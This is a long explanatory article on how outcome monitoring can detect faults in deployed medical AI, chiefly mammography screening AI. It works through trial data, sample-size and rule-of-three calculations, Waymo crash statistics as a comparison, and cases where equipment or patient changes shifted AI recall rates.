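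Much of the coverage was more confident. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes a 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed in the years after screening. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who leads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, called it a clinically relevant improvement in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The 12% comes from 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11 women. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These counts are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

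At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial did not test an AI reading alone. That radiologist could recall a woman with a low AI score, and women could also be recalled because they reported symptoms. Eleven of the trial's sixteen radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The AI and a mostly very experienced group of radiologists together missed the 82 interval cancers, so that count does not show how many the AI would have missed by itself. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

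### PRAIM: monitoring without a randomised trial

A health service that has already bought an AI will rarely randomise its patients, so its data will look more like those of PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to use software from the company Vara. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, 56.7% of the total, as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist was about to clear a highly suspicious examination and showed where to look again. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one radiologist had used the software.

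Letting the radiologists choose which software to use biased the comparison. Some used Vara's software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. This put too many healthy women in the AI group and too many women with cancer in the control group. The researchers learned of this during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

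They solved this by giving each examination a weight. They first estimated the probability that it would be read with AI, based on which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the AI for 80 of 100 normal-tagged examinations. Each of those 80 gets a weight of 0.2, and each of the other 20 gets a weight of 0.8, so each group counts as 16 examinations. A pair that used the AI for 99 of the 100 would add only about 1 to each group, because only one examination was read without AI and can serve as a comparison. The weighting changed the results considerably.

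| Measure | AI group, unweighted | Control group, unweighted | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Positive predictive value of biopsy | 59.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

In the unweighted figures, the AI group had more recalls, and a smaller share of its recalls and biopsies found cancer. After weighting, all three comparisons favoured the AI, although the difference in recalls was small enough to be due to chance. The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). A hospital manager who saw only the unweighted figures might well have concluded that the software caused needless recalls.

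There are good reasons to believe the weighted figures. The gain in detection stayed at 17.6% when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and whether it was the woman's first screening. They then repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should have shown no difference, and got an average difference of 0.8%. But its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could not rule out a bias more than half the size of the reported gain. Some of the paper's authors also work for Vara. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds an average detection gain of 22% in non-randomised studies and 13% in randomised and paired trials, and warns that bias in how patients were chosen would produce this pattern. But MASAI was randomised and found a larger gain than PRAIM, so PRAIM's result is at least plausible.

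PRAIM also shows some of what the AI and the radiologists each contributed. The safety net led radiologists to change their minds about 1,077 examinations, and 204 of the women examined had cancer. Another 20 women had cancers that the radiologists found even though the AI had tagged their examinations as normal. Screening would have missed these 20 cancers if nobody had read the examinations.

Eisemann and colleagues planned to study interval cancers after two to three years. The last women reached the two-year mark in February 2025, but the team does not appear to have published any interval cancer results by early December 2026. Their study, the largest of AI in routine screening, has so far shown that radiologists found more cancers with the software, but not whether they missed fewer.

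### When finding more cancers is not an improvement

Screening that finds more cancers may not miss fewer, mainly because of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. Unlike a false alarm, an overdiagnosed cancer is confirmed by biopsy. The woman has surgery, perhaps with radiotherapy, and nobody can tell afterwards that she did not need it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives published estimates of overdiagnosis that range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. Every overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success in both the detection rate and the positive predictive value.

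Much of the concern is about ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some cases become invasive cancer. In PRAIM, the AI group had 1.0 more cancers per 1,000 women than the control group, and 0.6 of that was ductal carcinoma in situ. The rate of invasive cancer was 5.2 per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.8 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

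The AI group in PRAIM also had fewer screen-detected grade 3 cancers, the most abnormal-looking invasive kind, at about 0.6 per 1,000 compared with 0.8 in the other group. AI cannot prevent cancers that are already present at screening, so either radiologists missed more of them with AI, the groups still differed after weighting, or the difference arose by chance among many comparisons. Counting interval cancers would help show which explanation is right.

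MASAI's extra cancers look more worth finding. Of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues found 21 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, of which 12 were high-grade, 9 intermediate and none low-grade. High-grade cases are the most likely to become invasive, so finding them early may well help.

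In the later results, the AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers than the double-reading group but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which brought the totals to 420 and 355. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, and a gap of 65 or more in either direction would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Many of the 65 may be cancers that women in the double-reading group also have and will learn of at their next screening. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm. If the AI merely found cancers sooner, the double-reading group should catch up over the following rounds, but if the gap never closes, some of the additional cancers were probably overdiagnosed. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that studies of future screening rounds are needed to understand the long-term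 benefits and risks.

A rise in sensitivity does not show that the AI prevented interval cancers, because overdiagnosis raises sensitivity too. Double reading found 262 cancers and missed 93, a sensitivity of 73.8%. If the AI had added 76 harmless cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338 of 431), more than two-thirds of the way to the 80.5% that Gommers and colleagues report. That assumption is extreme, given how many of the additional cancers were invasive, but it shows why a monitoring scheme should report the interval cancer rate separately as well as sensitivity.

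Breast radiologists faced this problem with tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles into a near-three-dimensional image. In early studies, it detected 0.5 to 2.7 more cancers per 1,000 women. The *Position paper on screening for breast cancer by the European Society*, which 30 national radiology bodies joined, nevertheless called for proof of fewer interval cancers before screening programmes adopted it outside trials, to avoid more overdiagnosis and higher costs.

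It took about a decade of studies to see that tomosynthesis probably prevents some interval cancers. A trial in Malmö found 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with tomosynthesis and 2.8 in the control group, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish study underlines potential value of digital breast tomosynthesis* (2021). But *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)* lists several other publications that did not confirm a reduction. *Interval breast cancer rates for tomosynthesis vs mammography population screening* later combined ten prospective studies with more than 500,000 women. It found about 3 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 screenings with tomosynthesis, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reduction was 5.5 per 10,000 among studies that compared women from the same region and period, so the answer depended on the choice of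 comparison group.

The result was much clearer for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see on a mammogram. Wang and colleagues report that adding MRI to these women's screening every two years cut interval cancers from about 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000, but caused about 80 false alarms per 1,000 screenings. Many of the additional cancers MRI found must therefore have been ones that would soon have caused symptoms.

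## How large must a fault be before outcomes reveal it?

MRI's effect on interval cancers was large enough to be clear, but ten studies of tomosynthesis left its much smaller effect uncertain. Likewise, outcomes from a modest number of women reveal a large fault in an AI, but detecting a small fault may take more women than a country screens in a year.

Chance can hide a fault when the group is small. MASAI's double-reading group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a service would expect about 18 in every 10,000 women, but the actual number will often fall anywhere from 10 to 25 by chance. If a faulty AI raised the expected number by 20%, from 18 to 21, nobody could detect the increase from one group of that size. In 100,000 women, the expected number would rise from 176 to 211, and the increase would start to become clear.

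### How many women a test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a fault of a given size when the fault is real. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups to compare two rates:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the normal rate and *p*₂ is the rate with the fault. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting both false rises and false falls, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80%. Together they contribute a factor of about 7.85. The part in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference between them.

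Suppose a fault doubles the interval cancer rate from 1.76 to 3.52 per 1,000:

- The part in brackets is 0.00176 × 0.99824 + 0.00352 × 0.99648, or about 0.00526.
- The squared difference is 0.00176², or about 0.0000031.
- Dividing the first by the second gives about 1,700, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 13,000 women per group.

For a 20% rise, to 2.11 per 1,000, the part in brackets is about 0.00386 and the squared difference is about 0.000000124. The result is about 245,000 women per group, or 18 times as many. Rare events require larger groups. In Gan's example, where an event affects 30% of one group and 50% of the other, 93 people per group are enough.

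The table adds other fault sizes. The last column shows how many extra interval cancers the AI group would have by the time the group was large enough for the test.

| Rise in interval cancers | Women needed per group | Additional interval cancers in the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,000 | 23 |
| 50% | 44,000 | 39 |
| 20% | 245,000 | 86 |
| 10% | 935,000 | 165 |

A smaller fault harms more women before the statistics reveal it, because it takes so much longer to find. Even then, the test has a one in five chance of missing it.

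MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 45% in interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues instead tested whether they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, which is also demanding. If the AI had been exactly as good as double reading, a trial with that many interval cancers would have had only about a one in four chance of passing. MASAI passed because the AI group happened to have fewer interval cancers. A failure would not have shown that the AI was worse. Gan points out that when a test finds no significant difference, there may be no difference or too little data to detect one.

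The usual limits of 5% and 20% also treat a false alarm as worse than a missed fault. That makes sense for a drug trial, where a false positive puts a useless drug on the market. In safety monitoring, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a missed fault means missed cancers. A service could reverse these limits and accept a 20% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real 20% rise. If it tested only for a rise, it would need about 193,000 women per group, fewer than before. But when there was no fault, one in five checks would still raise an alarm, and somebody competent would have to investigate each one.

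Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose that a hospital first write down how large a drop in performance it can tolerate, then test whether the AI has dropped by more than that. If the limit is 10%, a service that screens 50,000 women a year can work out at once that its own interval cancers will never reveal a drop that size in time.

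### A blind spot

The faults in the table affect everyone equally, but software often fails on a particular kind of case. Suppose an AI that reads alone misses every cancer in 1% of examinations, perhaps those of women with a certain type of breast implant. Ordinary screening would have found 6 cancers per 1,000 among these women. Suppose also that every missed cancer later appears as an interval cancer.

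Among 100,000 women, 1,000 fall into the blind spot and 6 of them have a cancer that the AI misses. Interval cancers rise from 176 to 182, but chance alone can easily move the total by 25 in either direction. The overall rate rises by 0.06 per 1,000, from 1.76 to 1.82. In the formula, the part in brackets is about 0.00357 and the squared difference is 0.0000000036, which gives nearly 8 million women per group.

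England screens 2.15 million women a year, so it would need more than three and a half years to fill the AI group, as long again to fill the comparison group, and then three more years for the last interval cancers to appear. England's own rates of 9 screen-detected and 3 interval cancers per 1,000 would lower the requirement to about 5.9 million women per group. But if half the missed cancers grew slowly enough to go undiagnosed until the next screening, interval cancers would rise by only 0.03 per 1,000, and the test would need about 31 million women per group.

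The cancer detection rate is available sooner, but it would fall only from 6 to 5.94 per 1,000, and detecting that drop would take about 26 million women per group. Meanwhile, in a programme of England's size, the AI would miss about 130 cancers a year that ordinary readers would have found.

Having experts re-read a random sample of examinations would not reliably reveal the fault either. A sample of 10,000, two years' work for someone who reads 5,000 a year, would contain about 100 examinations from the blind spot. Those 100 women would have 0.6 cancers among them on average, so the sample would more likely than not contain no missed cancer from the blind spot. The reviewers would have to read 50,000 examinations to have a 95% chance of including even one. A single missed cancer would also look like an ordinary mistake, since the AI will miss some cancers in other women too.

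One advantage of random review over counting outcomes is that each error comes with its image. After three or four such misses, an alert reviewer might notice that all the women had the same implant. Reviewing 2% of England's mammograms at random, or 43,000 examinations a year, would find two or three. Spotting the pattern could still take a year or two, but that's faster than waiting for outcomes from 8 million women.

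Reviewing the right group is much faster than either. Among 1,000 examinations of women with the implant, reviewers should find about six cancers that the AI missed, and the chance that there are none to find is about 0.2%. A test set is even faster, because a hospital could take images of five known cancers from its archive and test the AI on them in an afternoon. If the AI normally catches three in four cancers, the chance that it would miss all five by bad luck is about 0.1%. With either method, somebody would first have to suspect the implants, and choosing which groups to check is a separate problem.

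Outcome statistics improve just as much when auditors examine the affected group separately, because the overall average hides the fault. Among women with the implant, the interval cancer rate rises from 1.76 to 7.76 per 1,000, and about 2,100 women per group are enough to detect the increase. England screens that many women with the implant in about five weeks, although the cancers still take years to appear.

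Dolin and colleagues also criticise hospitals that monitor only average performance, and they list the search for affected subgroups as an open problem. Checking many subgroups produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 100 subgroups with a 5% limit on false alarms should expect about five, even if the AI has no fault. Lowering the limit to 0.05% for each subgroup raises the requirement from 2,100 to about 4,900 women, which is feasible in a national programme. The records must also include the trait that matters, which is a harder problem. More data will not produce a chart of the affected women if they share an implant that nobody recorded, or if the AI fails only when two or three ordinary traits occur together.

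### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A hospital that has just installed an AI may have no missed cancers to report, but how reassuring that is depends on how many women the hospital has screened with it.

If an event has probability *p* for each person, the chance that it happens to none of *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no events have occurred, the upper 95% limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is the largest *p* still reasonably consistent with the record. That limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

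Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who read about a procedure with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. The rule works well for more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 50 operations and no deaths can only say that the risk of death is probably below 6% (3/50), and a 6% risk would be alarming for many operations.

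*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a drug's trials. The rule also works for subgroups, such as one sex or age group. The upper limit it gives is a poor estimate of the risk itself and can be much too high, because small trials can rule out only large risks. If a drug's trials included only 300 patients, the limit for any side effect that did not occur is 1 in 100, even if the true risk is one in a million.

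Suppose a hospital screens its first 1,000 women with an AI and follow-up finds no interval cancers. The upper limit on the true rate is still 3 per 1,000, which is England's ordinary rate and well above MASAI's. This result therefore can't show that the AI is even as good as the readers it replaced. To bring the upper limit down to 1.76 per 1,000, the hospital would need about 1,700 women with no interval cancers, a result that even the best readers could not expect.

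Finding no cancers in a subgroup can be a strong warning if some were expected. If ordinary screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women with the implant, an AI that has screened 500 of them should have found three. If it has found none, the upper limit on its detection rate is 6 per 1,000 by the rule of three, so a normal rate is only just plausible. An auditor who watches 100 subgroups at the stricter limit would need to see about 1,270 women screened with no cancers detected to draw the same conclusion. Detection counts are available within months, so screen-detected cancers reveal a total failure in a known subgroup long before interval cancers do. A partial failure takes longer to detect, because an AI that still found half the cancers in the subgroup would not produce a run of zeros.

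### Self-driving cars

Car crashes are known about immediately, so tracking them for self-driving cars doesn't involve the long wait that interval cancers do. Rare events are still a problem, and the industry now has enough data to show how this affects outcome tracking in practice.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

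That is the best case, with no deaths at all. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate like that of human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure that rate to within 20%. This would take the same 100 cars 400 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. They also noted that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars become safer.

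Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Safety Impact*, the company's public crash record. The table compares Waymo's crashes over those miles with the crashes human drivers would have had on similar streets in the same five areas. The counts are calculated from the company's published rates and differences.

| Outcome | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
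|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Death alone | not published | not published | too few miles to test |

The first three differences are far too large to be chance. Differences in the milder outcomes became clear first because those outcomes are more common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. Insurance records also show large differences. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Against drivers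 of recent cars with modern safety systems, the differences were 86% and 90%.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would be about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even no deaths at all would be only borderline evidence of an improvement. The combined figure for serious injuries and deaths doesn't resolve the question either. It includes about three Waymo crashes, and if each had killed one person, the cars would have about the same death rate as human drivers. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test deaths separately.

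How long it takes to show that self-driving cars reduce deaths depends on the size of the reduction. If they cut deaths by 80%, about 700 million miles would give an 80% chance of showing it. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June, the fleet would reach that total around the middle of 2028. If they cut deaths by only 20%, it would take about 17 billion miles, or roughly 80 years at the same pace. Waymo's results came quickly because the improvement is so large. If a mammography AI is only slightly better or worse than a radiologist, outcomes would not reveal the difference as quickly.

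Waymo's results in individual cities show that having no crashes is weak evidence when few were expected. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta with no crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company expected about 1.2 such crashes from human drivers, who would have had none about 30% of the time. By the end of June, the expected number was 1.9 and the cars still had none, a result human drivers would have about 15% of the time. The company's chart shows a 100% reduction, but the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, well above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, the expected number was about ten over 67 million miles, so a zero there is convincing.

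All these figures come from Waymo or depend on its mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The difference in all crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

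To get those figures, the IIHS researchers had to go through the crash reports. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. So even in a field where outcomes are unusually visible, counting them depended on people judging individual cases. IIHS also found that the current reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Apart from Waymo, the companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage, but a company's cars could have an ordinary mix and still crash twice as often.

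An average across crash types can also hide a fault in one of them. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. They had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected, and these numbers are too small to show any difference. A fault that affected only head-on crashes could double their number without changing the overall crash rate much.

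For deaths, Waymo has used something like a test set of known cancers. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran the study itself, and a simulation can't test situations that nobody thought to include, but the study gave an answer about deaths years before data from real driving could.

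### Pooling, waiting and looking again

A service that screens too few women can pool its data with other services. Five services that each screen 50,000 women a year would together screen 250,000 in one year, enough to fill one group of the test for a 20% rise.

Pooling is less effective when each hospital uses only one method, either AI or human readers. Hospitals differ for reasons unrelated to the AI, and Gan warns that such clustering reduces the effective sample size. If each hospital contributes 10,000 women, chance alone typically moves its interval cancer rate by about 0.4 per 1,000. If the hospitals' true rates also typically differ by 0.4 per 1,000, the variance doubles, and so does the number of women needed, from 245,000 to about 490,000 per group. With 100,000 women from each hospital, each group would need about 11 times the original 245,000, because the differences between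 hospitals do not shrink as each one adds more women. Including more hospitals would help, as would comparing AI with human readers within each hospital, where most of those differences cancel out.

Enlarging the comparison group also has limited value. In an earlier dataset, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark exceeds about 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly narrows the uncertainty, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. In screening, if decades of records established the normal rate of interval cancers exactly, detecting a 20% rise would take about 118,000 women screened with AI, instead of 245,000 in each of two groups. Detecting the blind spot would take about 3.9 million. More old records would not reduce these numbers further, and the saving depends on the old rate still applying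 to women screened today.

Waiting longer helps because more women go through screening and more of their cancers appear. In Flanders, 37% of interval cancers appeared in the first year after screening. A service that counted only those would need about 660,000 women per group to detect a 20% rise, compared with 245,000 if it waited the full two years.

The software may not stay the same for that long. The product in Germany's PRAIM study had an update about every two months. England screens about 360,000 women in two months, so if the whole country used one product, a single version could assess enough women to reveal a 20% rise, though not the blind spot. A single hospital screens too few women for this and must combine versions. Waymo does the same in most of its research, explaining that splitting its miles into shorter periods would reduce statistical power. But a combined record can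 look good for a long time after a bad update. Suppose 900,000 women have been screened at the normal rate and a new version then doubles the rate for the next 100,000. The combined rate rises by only 10%. Waymo puts each new release through a separate safety review before it goes on the road, then uses the crash record to check whether the review process works.

Auditors will also want to look at the figures more than once, and every look is another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm limit on each test and a fresh batch of women each month, a good AI has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the auditor instead tests the growing total ten times, the chance is about 19%. Cumulative charts like those for surgeons allow for repeated looks, and a simpler remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned looks. With twelve looks, detecting a 20% rise then requires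 about 430,000 women per group instead of 245,000.

Clinical trials use a method that adds only a few per cent to the number of women needed. It sets a very strict limit for the early looks and relaxes it towards the end, so the early looks can catch only very large faults. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that control false alarms across many charts at once, however often someone checks them. Without a correction like these, an auditor who tested 100 subgroups every month at the 5% limit would get about 60 false alarms a year from an AI with no faults.

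## Can a change in the AI be told apart from a change in patients or equipment?

With data on enough women, an auditor can be confident that a rise in recalls or interval cancers is not due to chance, but the AI may not have caused it. The right response depends on the cause. A service can reverse a bad software update, or reset the operating point after buying new X-ray machines. If the service has screened more women at high risk, it may not need to do anything.

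### Changes outside the AI

Three kinds of change can affect the recall rate while the AI's software stays the same. The patients may change, for example because the service has started to invite younger women. The images may change because the hospital has replaced a machine or updated its image-processing software. Or the people around the AI may work differently, for example if arbitrators start to dismiss more of its flags.

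Computer scientists call a change in the incoming cases a "distribution shift". *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts these shifts by what has changed. Here X is the input, such as a mammogram, and Y is the correct answer, such as cancer or no cancer.

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the same input still calls for the same answer. An AI developed on elderly patients may be assessing younger ones.
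- **Label shift:** the disease becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but sick patients look the same as before. This happens in an outbreak.
- **Concept shift:** the same input now calls for a different answer, so P(Y|X) changes, perhaps because new guidelines define the disease differently.

Dolin and colleagues use the same three categories. These categories are of limited help to a hospital, because a new age group and a new X-ray machine both count as covariate shift. If the new age group is younger women, there is also label shift, because younger women have less breast cancer.

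A change in practice can alter the recall rate even when the AI's inputs stay the same. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares recall with and without AI in six studies. Recall was 20% lower with AI in a Danish programme and 13% higher in a Spanish one. The review concludes that whether recall rises or falls seems to depend on where a service sets the threshold and how it settles disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

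The vendor may also have changed the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that approved products receive regular updates. An update is the easiest cause to check, because a hospital can rerun the software on a fixed set of old mammograms and see whether the scores have changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) suggests a similar test for AI systems that grade other clinical AI. It warns that fixed cases cannot show whether a system is still reliable on current patients, and recommends that clinicians also review fresh cases.

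Changes in the AI, the patients and the equipment tend to produce different patterns in the service's records, if the service stores the AI's opinion separately from the final decision and records which machine took each image.

| Cause | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| AI software | The AI gives old images different scores |
| Patients | Human readers' recall rate changes too, but rates within groups of similar women stay the same |
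| Equipment | The AI's recall rate jumps on one machine, on the date that machine changed |
| Practice | The final recall rate changes, but the share of women the AI flags does not |

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The clearest case involving equipment comes from the NHS breast screening service in north-east Scotland. Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a commercial AI made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia did not affect the women's care. At the vendor's standard operating point, its recall rate would have been 47.7%, compared with the service's actual rate of 5.0%.

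Kheiron then chose a new operating point for this service. Using it, the researchers saw that Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five X-ray machines, at a different time on each. Data stored with each image showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards.

The evidence that the upgrade was responsible is unusually good. Nobody had updated Mia during the study. A change in the local population would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time, but these shifts came on different dates. The human first readers, who looked at the same images, were about as accurate after the upgrade as before. The new software had changed the images in a way that affected Mia but not the human readers.

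Kheiron eventually set one operating point for each version of the machine software. On the 45,444 examinations not used to set them, these operating points reduced Mia's recall rate to 13.0%. Mia would have made about 16,000 fewer recalls than at the standard operating point, but it would have flagged 277 of the 303 screen-detected cancers instead of 298. The first reader had flagged 261 and recalled 5.4% of the women.

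The recall rate alone revealed the problem, but to correct it Kheiron needed data from women with known outcomes, including 200 with confirmed cancer. Too few cancers had been found since the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply 35 more. A hospital that upgrades its machines today would face the same shortage when it needs a new operating point.

### Google's AI in London

The study by Kelly and colleagues shows how hard it is to find the cause when several things change together. The first part, described earlier, tested Google's AI on past mammograms. In the second, the AI ran at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. It assessed 9,266 women's mammograms, but the readers did not use its results.

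The team had set the operating points using data from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the AI was recalling far more women than the first human readers were, so the team raised the threshold at both services.

| | AI, first period | First reader, first period | AI, second period | First reader, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

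No follow-up results were available yet, so the team used the recall rate as a proxy. It wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and set a limit on the expected arbitration work. The new operating point met the recall target at the first service but missed it by a wide margin at the second.

Kelly and colleagues give several reasons for the drift, starting with newer equipment. In the earlier part of the study, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those X-rayed on an older Hologic model. The Aberdeen machines were also Selenia Dimensions, so two companies' products recalled too many women on the same model. Human readers had also become more specific since 2016, especially at the second service, which widened the gap between them and the AI. Finally, cancer was more common among the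 women in the second period than in the first. Kelly and colleagues do not estimate how much each factor contributed.

In the London test, the AI scored a randomly chosen breast with cancer higher than a randomly chosen breast without cancer about 98% of the time, the same as in the older data. This suggests that the threshold was wrong for the new images and that the AI had not become worse at recognising cancer. But the London figure is based on only 73 cancers, all of which screening had found.

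Resetting a threshold by the recall rate is risky because it lowers the rate whatever caused the rise. If the AI had been flagging more women because more of them had cancer, a stricter threshold would have sent some of those women home. In London, the first readers' low recall rates made an increase in cancer an unlikely explanation.

The figures also varied a lot from week to week, which Kelly and colleagues say makes drift hard to detect. The 73 cancers over about eight weeks average nine a week, and chance alone would often produce weekly counts anywhere from 4 to 15. Two months of data were too little to show whether the AI was equally accurate for different groups of women. The team estimates that showing that would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, more than twice the number in the whole London test.

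### When the patients change

A change in the mix of patients can change the recall rate even when nobody reads mammograms differently. Women at their first screening have no earlier mammograms for comparison, so readers recall more of them. In the main part of the Google study, 14% of the women were attending for the first time. The first human reader recalled 11.8% of these women and 5.5% of all women, which implies a recall rate of about 4.5% for the rest.

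Suppose the service starts inviting a new age group, and the share of first-time attenders rises to 30%. Among 10,000 women, the reader now recalls 354 of the 3,000 first-time attenders (11.8%) and 315 of the 7,000 others (4.5%), for a total of 669 (6.7%). An auditor who saw only the total would find that recalls had risen by about a fifth.

| | First-time attenders | Other women | All women, with 14% first-time | All women, with 30% first-time |
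|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 11.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| AI | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 6.6% |

The AI does not use earlier mammograms and treats the two groups much more alike, so its overall recall rate barely changes. At first it recalls one percentage point more than the human reader, and after the change it recalls slightly less. To an auditor who uses the reader as the benchmark, the AI would seem to have improved, although neither the AI nor the reader has changed.

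Standardisation removes the effect of a known difference in case mix. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, explain the two usual methods. Direct standardisation takes the new rate in each group and weights it by a fixed set of shares, here the original 14% and 86%:

0.14 × 11.8% + 0.86 × 4.5% = 5.5%

The result equals the old recall rate, so the reader's behaviour has not changed. Indirect standardisation instead applies the old rates to the new women to get the expected number of recalls. Here the expected and actual numbers are both 669, a ratio of 1.

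Now suppose the reader has also become more cautious and recalls 5.5% of the women who have been screened before. The overall rate rises to 7.4%, but the standardised rate is only 6.4%. Of the 1.9 percentage point rise, about 0.9 comes from the reader and the rest from the new case mix. By the indirect method, the service had 739 recalls, 10% more than the 669 expected.

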